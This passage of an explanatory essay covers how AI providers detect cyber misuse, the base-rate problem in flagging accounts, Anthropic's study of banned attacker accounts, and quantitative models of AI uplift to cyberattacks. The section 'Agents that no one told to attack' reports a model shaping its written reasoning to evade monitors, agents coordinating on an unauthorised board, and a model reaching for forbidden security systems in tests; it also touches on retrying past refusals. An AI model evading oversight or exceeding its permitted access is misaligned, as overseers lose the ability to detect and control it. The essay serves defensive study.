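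If the stranger uses a hosted AI model, however, the company that runs it (the *provider*) receives every request and may be the first outsider able to notice the preparations. But it also receives requests from a huge number of other people, some of whom ask the same questions for good reasons.

### From one request to linked accounts

The narrowest check covers a single request and the model's answer. The model may refuse, or a *classifier* (an automated system that estimates whether text is harmful) may block the exchange. This check is fast enough to stop an answer before the user sees it, but it works poorly against the neutrally worded requests that Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested.

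Users can also retry after a refusal. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass its models' cyber refusals, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, eight attempts would have about an even chance of producing at least one answer. A check that treats each request separately would ignore earlier refusals.

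Looking at the whole conversation helps to recognise precursor activity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the conversation as a whole can reveal a user's harmful intent, although typically no single message does. Those tests concern self-harm and violence, but the same reasoning applies to someone who divides a cyberattack into small technical questions.

Because that person can open a new conversation for each question, providers also look at accounts. OpenAI says its safeguards are now better at using context from several conversations. It has also trained Astra to refuse more kinds of cyber requests from accounts OpenAI considers higher risk.

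The widest analysis covers several accounts that the same people appear to control. It can reveal an operation that looks minor in each account, but it can also link accounts wrongly. Consultants at one security firm may work on the same client from different accounts, and a thief's use of a stolen API key appears under the owner's name. A link between accounts is therefore a reason to investigate, but weak grounds for closing them all.

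The wider views generally take longer. Some ARTEX users gained privileged access in under three hours, so a weekly review of accounts would have identified them too late. OpenAI therefore combines immediate checks with later analysis. When activity looks unsafe, OpenAI may block the answer, pass the request to a safer or less capable model, or refer the case for enforcement. Automated and human reviewers then assess how severe the conduct is and whether the user has repeated it.

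### The evidence in a sequence

Suppose someone asks a model which haulage firms use a particular remote-access product, what a recent security fix for that product changed, how to write a program that contacts many servers, and why security software might block that program. A salesperson could ask the first question, and a system administrator could ask any of the others. Together, the questions look more like preparations for an attack on Harrow.

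Combining weak signals can have a large effect. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and each of these four questions is five times as common among attackers as among other users. One question raises the chance that the account belongs to an attacker from 0.01 per cent to 0.05 per cent. If the questions are independent signals, each multiplies the odds by five, and together they raise the chance to about 6 per cent. That is enough to justify looking more closely at the account, but not closing it.

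Real signals are rarely independent. A student on a security course might ask all four questions in an afternoon, so the true figure would be lower. The connections between the questions can help separate the student from the attacker. If each step uses the results of the previous one, and those results come from a company's live network, a classroom exercise is less likely.

An attacker can reword a request more easily than they can skip a step the attack requires. In *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, Beckwith (2026) makes the related argument that companies defending their own networks against AI cyberattacks need to look beyond traditional indicators and detect attacks by behaviour.

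### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues provide unusually detailed evidence of what attackers ask a model to do. They selected 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned in the year to March 2026 and that had enough detail to analyse. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the attack techniques from the summaries and matched these to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observed actions, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

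That is an average of 16.7 actions per account, close to the median of 16 different techniques. An "action" therefore probably means one technique recorded for one account, however many requests the user made. If so, the data show how many attackers used a technique with Claude's help, but not how heavily they relied on it.

| Use of AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
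| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security tools | About 55% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare. Of the accounts, 560 were used to write malware and 54 for lateral movement. MITRE considers writing malware the kind of work that is hard for a target to see.

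However, the bans could explain part of the difference. If Anthropic closes an account while its owner is still writing malware, the owner can't use that account inside a victim's network later. Other attackers may have done the later stages by hand or with another company's model. The 6.5 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how many of these attackers eventually moved through a network.

### How the risk score works

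Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 using their AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which has three components.

| Component | Maximum points | What it assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | How clear the user's malicious intent is, their technical skill, intelligence about them and their efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how easily the user's interface lets them automate it |
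| Impact | 30 | The actual or potential consequences of the AI's help |

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack fails if any of them is missing. ARiES adds them. Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally creates a self-spreading exploit. If this user scored 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact, multiplying the scores would give zero and hide the case. Adding them gives 50, so an investigator would still see that the model had produced something dangerous.

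Because the score is a sum, it also picks up an attacker who has finished writing malware but hasn't used it on anyone. A provider most wants to intervene at that stage. The drawback is that the score measures how concerning Anthropic considers a case and can't predict whether an attack will succeed.

Outsiders can't easily check that view. Claude graded each user's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools, and Anthropic's own classifiers and investigators assessed the impact. An expert who gave Claude short, vague instructions might have looked like a beginner.

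### A rise from 33 to 56 per cent

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months of the study to 56 per cent in the second. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes this as "consistent with" AI making attackers more dangerous. That is a more careful claim than the longer study's headline finding that the number of such attackers is growing. A rise in the share of banned accounts that score as medium risk or higher can't establish that their number is growing, because the total number of banned accounts could have fallen.

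The attackers' requests changed in the expected direction. Discovery of accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 per cent and automated data theft by 6.2 per cent, while phishing fell by 8.6 per cent and the development of malware and other tools by 12 per cent. But these changes are small compared with the 1.7-fold rise in the share of riskier accounts, and the median number of techniques stayed at 16. If many accounts had been scoring just below the border between low and medium risk, a rise of a few points could have moved them into medium risk.

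Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Stronger models could have contributed too, since the score depends partly on how much the model could enable the harm. In that case, attackers could have become more dangerous without much change in what they asked for.

### Technique counts, stages and software

The number of techniques a user employed was a weak indicator of skill in this study, although security teams have often treated a wide range of techniques as a sign of a skilled attacker. The least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic. The number of techniques also correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27) and accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in scores. GTG-1002, the state-sponsored espionage group, received the maximum score with 30 techniques, fewer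 than several low-risk users employed.

The stage at which attackers used AI was more informative. The 54 accounts that used it for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues found that lateral movement predicted a high score better than any other technique. The highest-risk users also used certain techniques from inside a network, including stealing credentials and installing webshells, three to five times as often as the whole group.

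Part of this finding may come from how Anthropic built the score. Someone already inside a company's network will tend to get more points for impact than someone testing malware at home. Guru and colleagues checked for a similar problem with technical skill by removing it from the score, and the ranking of accounts hardly changed. They describe no such test for the stage of the attack. They also have no independent measure, such as the damage each user went on to do, to show that the high scorers were the most dangerous.

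Even if the score is right, requests for help with lateral movement would be a poor warning sign on their own. Only 54 users made such requests, while at least a third of the 832 accounts were medium risk or higher, so relying on these requests would miss more than four-fifths of those accounts. The warning would also come late, when the attacker was probably already inside a network.

Anthropic expects the stage of an attack to become a weaker marker as more attackers use AI inside networks. It considers *scaffolding*, the software that attackers build around a model so that it can carry out several stages by itself, a more durable marker. But a month after Anthropic published the study, ARTEX made such software available ready-made to anyone who downloaded it. A beginner using ARTEX could then look the same to the provider as an expert who had written similar software.

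Using an agent does not by itself identify an attacker. 80 per cent of the banned users had misused Claude Code, but many legitimate programmers use it too. Anthropic is developing ways to detect agents that carry out several stages of an attack and choose their next move without human direction. A provider would need to look at what an agent was doing as well as how long it had worked alone, because a programmer may leave an agent to fix bugs all night.

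### Gaps in MITRE's catalogue

All 13,873 actions fitted categories in ATT&CK, but Guru and colleagues found that the catalogue had no entry for the behaviour that distinguished the most dangerous users. Version 18 of ATT&CK had entries for each technique in an attack, but not for an AI agent that ran the whole sequence, chose the targets or decided what to do after an unexpected result. If a person and an agent each broke into Harrow using the same 30 techniques, the two attacks would look identical in a list of techniques, although the agent's owner could attack 200 other firms the same night.

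The perfect fit between the actions and the ATT&CK catalogue is unsurprising, because Guru and colleagues began by extracting the kinds of behaviour that ATT&CK describes. Any behaviour without an entry was unlikely to appear in their counts.

The proposed new categories cut across the existing ones. This makes sense because ATT&CK's tactics are goals, and an agent can pursue any of them autonomously. A record would therefore need to state both what the attacker did and how much of it an agent decided.

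MITRE had already begun to cover attackers' use of AI. Version 19 of ATT&CK, released in April 2026, added two AI-related techniques, according to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*. The same release split Defense Evasion, the largest category in Anthropic's study, so researchers comparing newer data with the study will have to regroup one of the two datasets.

In October, MITRE also added an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. The intruder gave a language model a document listing techniques and procedures to use under particular conditions. MITRE cites this document as an example of Develop Capabilities, the technique that also covers ordinary malware writing. An analyst who counted only the uses of that technique therefore could not tell a playbook for an AI from a hand-written program.

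### Why most alarms are false

Attackers are rare among a provider's customers, and this limits what even a good detector can do. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers. An automated check flags 95 per cent of the attackers but also flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It catches 95 attackers, along with 9,999 innocent users:

95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9 per cent

More than 99 of every 100 flags are wrong, even though the check classifies 99 per cent of accounts correctly. This is called the *base-rate problem* because the share of wrong flags depends on how common attackers are among the accounts checked.

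The provider now applies a second check to the flagged accounts. This check catches 80 per cent of attackers and also has a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. If its errors are independent of the first check's, the numbers change as follows.

| | Attackers | Innocent users | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | – |
| Accounts the first check flags | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
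| Accounts both checks flag | 76 | 100 | 43% |

The second check makes human review practical. If an investigator needs half an hour per account, reviewing every account the first check flagged would take about 5,000 hours, while reviewing the 176 that both checks flagged would take 88 hours. But requiring both flags means the provider misses 24 attackers instead of five.

Improving the first check's detection rate would achieve far less. Even if it caught all 100 attackers, only 1 per cent of its flags would be correct. Cutting its false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise that share to nearly 9 per cent.

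The provider can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. After the first check, it might make the model more cautious with an account, which causes limited harm if the suspicion is wrong. Closing accounts at that point would shut out about 105 innocent customers for every attacker.

The second check helps this much only if it relies on different evidence. If both checks look for the same alarming words, they'll tend to flag the same innocent people, so the second will remove few errors. A check on individual requests followed by one on weeks of account activity would probably do better, though both would still make some of the same mistakes.

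Anthropic's study doesn't provide the figures needed to do this calculation with real data, because it covers only accounts that had already been banned. It compares attackers with one another, but a provider needs to know how they differ from innocent users. The strongest marker of risk in the study could therefore be very weak evidence that an account belongs to an attacker. For example, 6.5 per cent of the banned accounts used AI for lateral movement. If one innocent account in 1,000 did so too, a million accounts that included 100 attackers would contain about 1,000 innocent users with this warning sign and only six or seven attackers with it.

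The study may also overrepresent people who made the mistakes that Anthropic's detectors already look for. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches isn't an independent check, because it used 11 months of the same data.

### Legitimate security testers

Professional testers are the innocent users most likely to trigger both checks. A consultant hired to test Harrow's network will look for exposed systems, study recent fixes, write exploits and move from machine to machine, in the same order as a criminal would. The provider can't see the contract that permits the work, and attackers such as GTG-1002 have posed as testers.

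Suppose 1,000 of the 9,999 innocent users whom the first check flags are testers, and the second check flags 80 per cent of these testers because their work resembles an attack. The second check would then flag about 890 innocent users instead of 100, and the share of correct flags would fall from 43 to 8 per cent. If the provider had already verified the testers and excluded them from the checks, the share would rise to 46 per cent. Verification programmes, which also give approved defenders wider access to a model, can therefore make it easier to find attackers among the remaining users. They also make a verified account worth stealing, so the provider would still need some checks on verified accounts.

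OpenAI admits that Astra's safeguards can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. If they pause a task while a consultant is investigating an intrusion at Harrow, the intruder gets more time.

### Privacy

To recognise a sequence, a provider has to keep earlier requests, or at least some record of them, and connect them with a person. Those requests may contain medical questions, a company's unpublished code or a lawyer's notes about a client. Linking accounts is even more intrusive, because people sometimes use different accounts to keep parts of their lives separate.

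False alarms are also a privacy problem. If staff read the conversations behind every flag from the first check in the example, they would intrude on nearly 10,000 innocent people to find 95 attackers. Running the second automated check before staff read anything reduces the number of innocent people affected to about 100. OpenAI has a safeguard that combines "safety signals" from separate conversations. Keeping a limited signal could be less intrusive than keeping full transcripts, but it would leave a wrongly suspected user and the reviewer with less evidence.

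Deleting records quickly protects everyone, but it favours patient attackers. A provider that kept records for 30 days could see all four hours of the PaperCut attacker's preparation, but only part of an espionage group's three months of work. Evidence from recent campaigns suggests that even a short retention period would cover many of the fast attacks, which also leave defenders the least time to respond.

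### Agents that no one told to attack

The Hugging Face attack also had precursors, such as the agents' messages on an unauthorised board. These came from a provider's own agents rather than a malicious customer, so a provider has to monitor its own agents to catch this kind of activity.

OpenAI monitors Astra with classifiers that examine the model's written reasoning and actions, and stop activity that may be unauthorised. An agent may write down a plan before acting on it, which gives the provider an advantage it lacks with human attackers. But the Astra system card reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to.

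This makes a fall in the number of alarms hard to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or its misbehaviour may have been harder to detect. A test based on actions gives firmer evidence. OpenAI gave both models very difficult hacking tasks, with tempting security systems nearby that they weren't supposed to touch. Sol tried to access them in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that a model that doesn't fail in its tests may still be unreliable in other settings, and that models may sometimes recognise a test.

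### Models outside the provider's view

A provider can monitor only the models it runs, so OpenAI could not have examined the PaperCut attacker's requests to a DeepSeek model. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer sends no requests to any provider.

Attackers can also use models from several providers in one operation. If one model explains a patch, another writes the exploit and a third sorts the stolen data, each provider sees only a fragment that could have an innocent purpose. Providers can partly make up for this by sharing what they find. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic shares technical indicators and attackers' methods with partners in government and industry. Sharing indicators is easier to justify than sharing customers' conversations, but providers usually do it after somebody has recognised the attack.

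Better monitoring may also push some attackers towards unmonitored models, so a later fall in the number of banned accounts could mean either that there were fewer attackers or that more of them had moved to those models.

When no provider can see the preparations, defenders must rely on traces that attackers leave elsewhere. MITRE suggests comparing new malware with earlier samples for similarities in code, and tracking the digital certificates that attackers use on internet sites. It also advises defenders to focus on related stages they can observe, such as command and control. Harrow would watch for a server that suddenly starts contacting an unfamiliar address, although the intruder would already be inside by then.

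## Estimating the risk in numbers

A provider that can recognise some misuse still has to judge how much harm its model could add. If told that AI will "significantly" increase ransomware attacks, one reader may picture a rise of 10 per cent and another a tenfold rise. An estimate of harm in dollars per year makes such disagreements visible. It can also look more certain than it is, so readers need to know how the modellers arrived at it.

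### Multiplying four factors

A simple formula estimates the harm that one kind of attack does in an average year:

Expected harm per year = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 50 gangs each attack four haulage firms like Harrow every year. One attack in 20 succeeds and costs the victim $2 million. The gangs make 200 attacks, ten succeed, and the expected harm is $20 million a year. (The earlier calculation of the cost per successful attack measured what a gang spends, while this one measures what the victims lose.)

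Now suppose that an AI model raises every factor by 20 per cent.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 50 | 60 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 4 | 4.8 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 6% |
| Harm per success | $2 million | $2.4 million |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $41.5 million |

The harm roughly doubles, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 2.07. A developer that tested only whether attacks succeed more often would find a 20 per cent rise and miss the increases in the other three factors.

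### Building a risk model in six steps

In December 2025, Malcolm Murray and colleagues applied this formula to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risks, led the project.

The team first chose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. It kept combinations that were realistic, had often occurred, differed from one another and seemed likely to benefit from AI. It graded attackers by *operational capacity* (OC), a scale from the American research institute RAND. The scale runs from OC1, an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, to OC5, which is comparable to 1,000 experts with years and up to $1 billion.

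| Attacker | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing to redirect invoice payments | Small and medium-sized firms |
| OC2 | Data theft with bought passwords, then extortion | Organisations with sensitive data, such as law firms |
| OC2 | Phishing to steal access and sell it | Small and medium-sized firms |
| OC3 | Denial of service | Banks, retailers and telecoms companies |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Small and medium-sized firms |
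| OC3 | Ransomware | Large companies |
| OC4 | Sabotage | A regional electricity company |
| OC4 | Sabotage | A much larger electricity company |
| OC5 | Espionage with malware that rewrites itself | A weapons and aerospace contractor |

The team left out scenarios in which it expected AI to make little difference, so a finding that AI increases the risk in most of the others is less informative than it sounds.

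In the second step, the team divided each attack into ATT&CK tactics and kept those whose failure would end the attack. If an attack has a 50 per cent chance of getting in, then a 40 per cent chance of running its code, then a 50 per cent chance of spreading, and then a 50 per cent chance of encrypting the files, it succeeds 5 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5). For some tactics, an attacker can try more than one method. If two independent methods work 40 and 30 per cent of the time, at least one works 58 per cent of the time.

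The third step was to estimate a *baseline*, the harm that attackers would do if AI gave them negligible help. The team used police and government figures, security companies' reports and past cases, and an expert reviewed each baseline. The data are poor because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide successful attacks. A baseline is still needed because a 10 per cent rise in a rare crime could matter less than a 1 per cent rise in a common one. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, offers a baseline for cybercrime as a whole.

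The fourth step was to choose *key risk indicators*, measurements that give indirect evidence of risk. Murray and colleagues used scores on two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. Its tasks have no reliable difficulty ranking, so the team had AI models rank them and asked an expert to check part of the list.

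For the fifth step, experts estimated the uplift. They imagined a model that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty, then estimated how many attackers there would be, how often each would attack, how likely each tactic would be to succeed and how much damage would follow. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts and nine accepted. Each made about 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and revised them. This took so long that the experts covered only one scenario, ransomware against smaller firms. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates in the role of five invented experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers.

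The sixth step combined everything in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which others. The arrows ran from the benchmark scores to the four factors. A computer picked one expert's estimates at random, drew a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and calculated the harm. It repeated this many times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, to produce a spread of possible harms.

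### Three kinds of uplift

Murray and colleagues separate the ways AI could help attackers. *Efficacy uplift* is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. In the haulage example, this is 6 ÷ 5, or 1.2.

*Volume uplift* is the same comparison for the total number of attacks. The gangs' total rises from 200 attacks a year to 288, a volume uplift of 1.44. This resembles Google DeepMind's "throughput uplift", except that it also includes attacks by people who would not otherwise have attacked.

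*Target uplift* means that attackers can take on larger or better-defended victims. A gang that moved from haulage firms to airports might do far more damage without attacking or succeeding more often. Target uplift has no formula, so the team looked for it by comparing the small and large targets in the ransomware and sabotage scenarios.

### What the model found

The team compared the baseline with AI at the level of the best models of October 2025 and with AI at a "saturated" level, where it could solve even the hardest benchmark tasks in the risk model.

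The 2025 level of AI increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. The harm was higher still at the saturated level. Uplift had no clear relationship to the attackers' skill, and no single factor explained most of it across the scenarios. The number of attacks per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts expected gangs to worry about the police.

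AI at the 2025 level improved the chance of success in every scenario except espionage and data theft with bought passwords. The number of attacks grew most in amateur phishing and data theft. Evidence that AI shifted attackers towards larger targets was mixed. Ransomware gangs showed no clear move towards large companies. More state teams attacked the large electricity company as AI improved, but successful attacks on it grew less than those on the small one.

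In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the 2025 level of AI appeared to *reduce* the harm. The simulated experts' rationale was that unreliable tools would hinder a skilled team. That is plausible, since Claude's false reports slowed down the GTG-1002 spies, although the spies evidently still found Claude worth using.

However, part of the reduction comes from the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as harm, the model calculates an average as

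(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline harm is most likely $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $15 million, with an average of $4 million. If a simulated expert then says that AI raises the most likely harm to $2.5 million, but gives a range of $1 million to $5 million, the average falls to $2.7 million. The model's risk estimate therefore falls even though the expert predicted a worse typical attack. Murray and colleagues found that Claude often narrowed the baseline's lopsided ranges like this.

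Both human experts and Claude made estimates for one ransomware scenario, and comparing them gives some idea of the uncertainty. Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70 per cent lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' figure for the increase in total harm could be more than ten times Claude's. The human estimates also included a few very high values, which pulled the average above the middle half of the results.

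The other eight scenarios may therefore understate the risk, unless the human experts were wrong. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions, but thinks they can help set priorities. Even the rankings call for caution, because phishing has the largest uplift at the 2025 level although neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive anyone.

### GovAI's model of computer worms

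In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) use a much simpler model to study one kind of attack, the *worm*, which is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer without its creator having to break into each one. They focus on worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data, like WannaCry and NotPetya, which they estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively in 2017.

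They argue that the main bottleneck is an "elite exploit", which takes over a computer without the victim doing anything, lets the attacker run code with an administrator's rights or higher, and works on more than 10 million systems. The worms WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits that the US National Security Agency developed and an outside group leaked in April 2017. Both worms appeared within about two months of the leak, which suggests that the exploit was the part their creators had lacked.

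Willing attackers seem much easier to find. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers released many worms, including ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million systems. Better email filters and regular updates then made such attacks much harder.

The model divides attackers into five classes that match RAND's levels. For each class, it multiplies the chance that an attacker would be *able* to release such a worm by the chance that at least one would be *willing* to do so within a year. If p₁ to p₅ are the results for the five classes, the chance of at least one attack is

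1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Adding the five chances would double-count years in which more than one class attacks. Multiplying the combined chance by the damage per attack gives the expected damage from the first major worm of the year. The model covers only the first because that attack might inspire imitators or frighten companies into improving their security.

Halstead and Righetti estimated willingness themselves and also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with very good records in forecasting tournaments.

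| Class of attacker | Authors | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professional hacker working alone | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Team of ten | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State-level team of 100 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State-level team of 1,000 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

This example applies the formula to the paper's figures for willingness and invented figures for ability. Suppose hobbyists have no chance of building such a worm, lone professionals have a 1 per cent chance, and the three kinds of team have chances of 10, 50 and 100 per cent. The chance of a major worm is then about 6 per cent a year. If AI raises the lone professionals' chance to 25 per cent without making anyone more willing to attack, the overall chance rises to about 25 per cent. If each attack does $10 billion of damage, the expected damage rises from $0.6 billion to $2.5 billion a year.

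The formula may understate this effect, because it has no separate entry for the number of attackers. The survey suggests there are 10,000 to 100,000 lone professionals. If ten of them were willing and each had an independent 25 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 94 per cent. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate entry might have been better.

### How much damage worms could do

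For their main estimate, Halstead and Righetti asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of lone professionals to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. They assumed that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards. Their risk model implies an extra $1 billion to $10 billion of expected damage a year.

Respondents also estimated the total risk directly. Their median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

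A worst case could be much larger. WannaCry contained a kill switch, which a researcher activated after about seven hours, and NotPetya mainly targeted Ukraine. The report estimates the damage that versions without these limits could have done in 2017.

| Method | Implied damage |
|---|---|
| WannaCry spreads at the same rate for another two to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| NotPetya does the same proportionate damage to the world economy as Ukraine's finance minister claimed it did to Ukraine's | $408 billion |
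| The world replaces 5 per cent of its computers at $500 each | $50 billion |
| Scenarios for a similar worm from the insurance market Lloyd's | $85 billion to $193 billion |

The report gives $25 billion for the replacement method, but 100 million computers at $500 each would cost $50 billion. Its final estimate is about $100 billion. The highest estimates don't account for defenders disconnecting machines as the worm spreads. They also assume that damage keeps rising with the number of infections, although a company may have to close once a tenth of its computers fail.

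Halstead and Righetti conclude that developers have good initial reasons to test for this ability and to consider safeguards if it appears. A rough estimate is enough to support this conclusion, because even at the lower end of their range, the extra damage would be $1 billion a year.

### When the factors depend on each other

Multiplying the chances of success at each step can give the wrong chance of success for the whole attack. Suppose a gang's attack has two steps. At the half of firms that are badly defended, the gang completes each step 90 per cent of the time, and at the other half, 10 per cent of the time. Each step therefore succeeds half the time across all firms, and multiplying gives a 25 per cent chance of completing both. The correct figure is 41 per cent, because a gang that completes the first step has probably picked a badly defended firm.

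Murray and colleagues reply that they asked experts for the chance of each step *given* success at the previous one. In this example, that chance is 82 per cent for the second step, and multiplying it by 50 per cent gives the correct answer. They also estimate every step for a stated level of AI, which accounts for one reason several steps might become easier together.

This works for longer attacks if nobody can reach a step without completing all the earlier ones. But the team says that its list of steps doesn't have to follow the order of a real attack, and that attackers may use a tactic several times. An attacker may then succeed at the previous step on the list without having completed all the ones before it.

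The same difficulty affects the four main factors. Suppose AI enables 50 novice gangs to start attacking haulage firms, and only 1 per cent of their attacks succeed. Doubling the number of gangs in the formula gives $40 million of harm a year, but the novices would add only two successful attacks, bringing the total to $24 million. The formula gives the correct figure only if the expert also lowers the average chance of success to 3 per cent.

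Drawing all the values in each round of the simulation from a single expert accounts for another kind of dependence, the one between an expert's estimates for different factors. If one expert thinks that AI raises every factor by 10 per cent and another says 50 per cent, their estimates of total harm are 1.5 and 5.1 times the baseline, an average of 3.3. Averaging their answers for each factor before multiplying would give only 2.9, and would hide how much the experts disagreed.

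### Experts who picture different attacks

Experts can also give different numbers because they have different attacks in mind. In the ransomware workshop, some thought AI would bring in few new gangs, because the hardest part is getting an established group to accept you. One such group, LockBit, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts pictured newcomers working alone with old ransomware code. Experts could therefore agree on what a model can do and still disagree on the number of attackers.

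Some answers are hard to explain. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline for a factor that AI was supposed to increase, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

Murray and colleagues used written reasons and a discussion between rounds to reduce such misunderstandings, and argue that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. The willingness table supports this argument because it makes it easy to see that the worm estimates depend heavily on teams of ten, a class that includes criminal gangs, industrial spies and terrorist groups. The authors' figure of 4 per cent reflects criminals' strong reasons to avoid worms, while someone thinking of terrorists might well choose a higher figure. Only four experts answered that part of the survey, and respondents could not discuss their answers.

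A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested asking experts directly about the annual risk rather than about each technique. This avoids errors that grow when estimates are multiplied together, but makes it harder to see why people disagree. GovAI tried both methods and got increases of a similar size. The agreement is mildly reassuring, although many of the same people used both methods after reading the same background material.

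### Defenders who adapt

Neither model fully accounts for defenders who respond to AI. In the haulage example, AI raises the harm from $20 million to $41.5 million. If the firms then improved their monitoring and halved the gangs' chance of success, the harm would fall to about $20.7 million, almost cancelling the effect of AI.

Murray and colleagues left out new defences because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, though they say later versions could include them. Their figures are therefore more useful as a warning about the near future than as a forecast for several years ahead.

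Halstead and Righetti also leave benefits to defenders out of their formula, but they asked respondents what would happen if trusted defenders got a model four months before everyone else. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought this would reduce the risk, but they disagreed about how much. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough.

Both models assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI. Murray and colleagues suggest adding another factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. This factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds. If safeguards prevented half of the extra $21.5 million in the haulage example, the total would fall from $41.5 million to about $31 million. Halving the total would be wrong, because the safeguards don't stop attacks that need no AI.

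### Rare disasters

An average can hide rare but very costly attacks. Suppose that of every 1,000 successful attacks, 999 cost $1 million each and one costs $1 billion. The average is about $2 million, the same as in the haulage example. But with ten successes a year, the billion-dollar attack happens only about once a century, and the harm in a typical year is $10 million rather than the $20 million the average suggests.

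Past data would probably not include a disastrous attack, because the chance of seeing none in ten years is about 90 per cent. If AI doubled the chance that a successful attack became a disaster, the expected harm would rise by half, but that increase would probably not appear in the records for years.

Murray and colleagues accept this criticism. An average should include disasters, but experts find very small chances hard to estimate, and the team asked them only for a best guess and a plausible range. The team suggests modelling extreme losses separately, and notes that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount, which is the form some proposed risk thresholds take. GovAI asks for this kind of estimate in its question about worms that cause at least $10 billion of damage.

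### When AI outgrows the estimates

The December 2025 model takes as input the hardest task that an AI can solve, but AI systems don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result the team had was for OpenAI's o3, which found five of the flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113, which falls between the sum of the ranks from 1 to 14 (105) and the sum from 1 to 15 (120), so the team treated o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. o3 had actually solved only two of those 14 tasks, along with three much harder ones.

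That result was already old when the team used it, and Murray and colleagues say it probably led them to underestimate the uplift. AI models have since solved AISI's hardest cyber range, so the saturated estimates may now be closer to reality than those for 2025. Because the team's experts also made estimates for abilities no model yet had, anyone can enter a new benchmark score without holding another workshop. But the scale ends at the hardest task, so two models that both solve it get the same risk estimate, even if one is far more capable.

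In GovAI's survey, the median expert expected AI to give a quarter of lone professionals elite exploits in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now call the dates conservative. They think the condition was still unmet when they published, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that a downloadable model as capable as Mythos would meet it. Their estimate of the damage assumes the condition is met, so it doesn't depend on the date.

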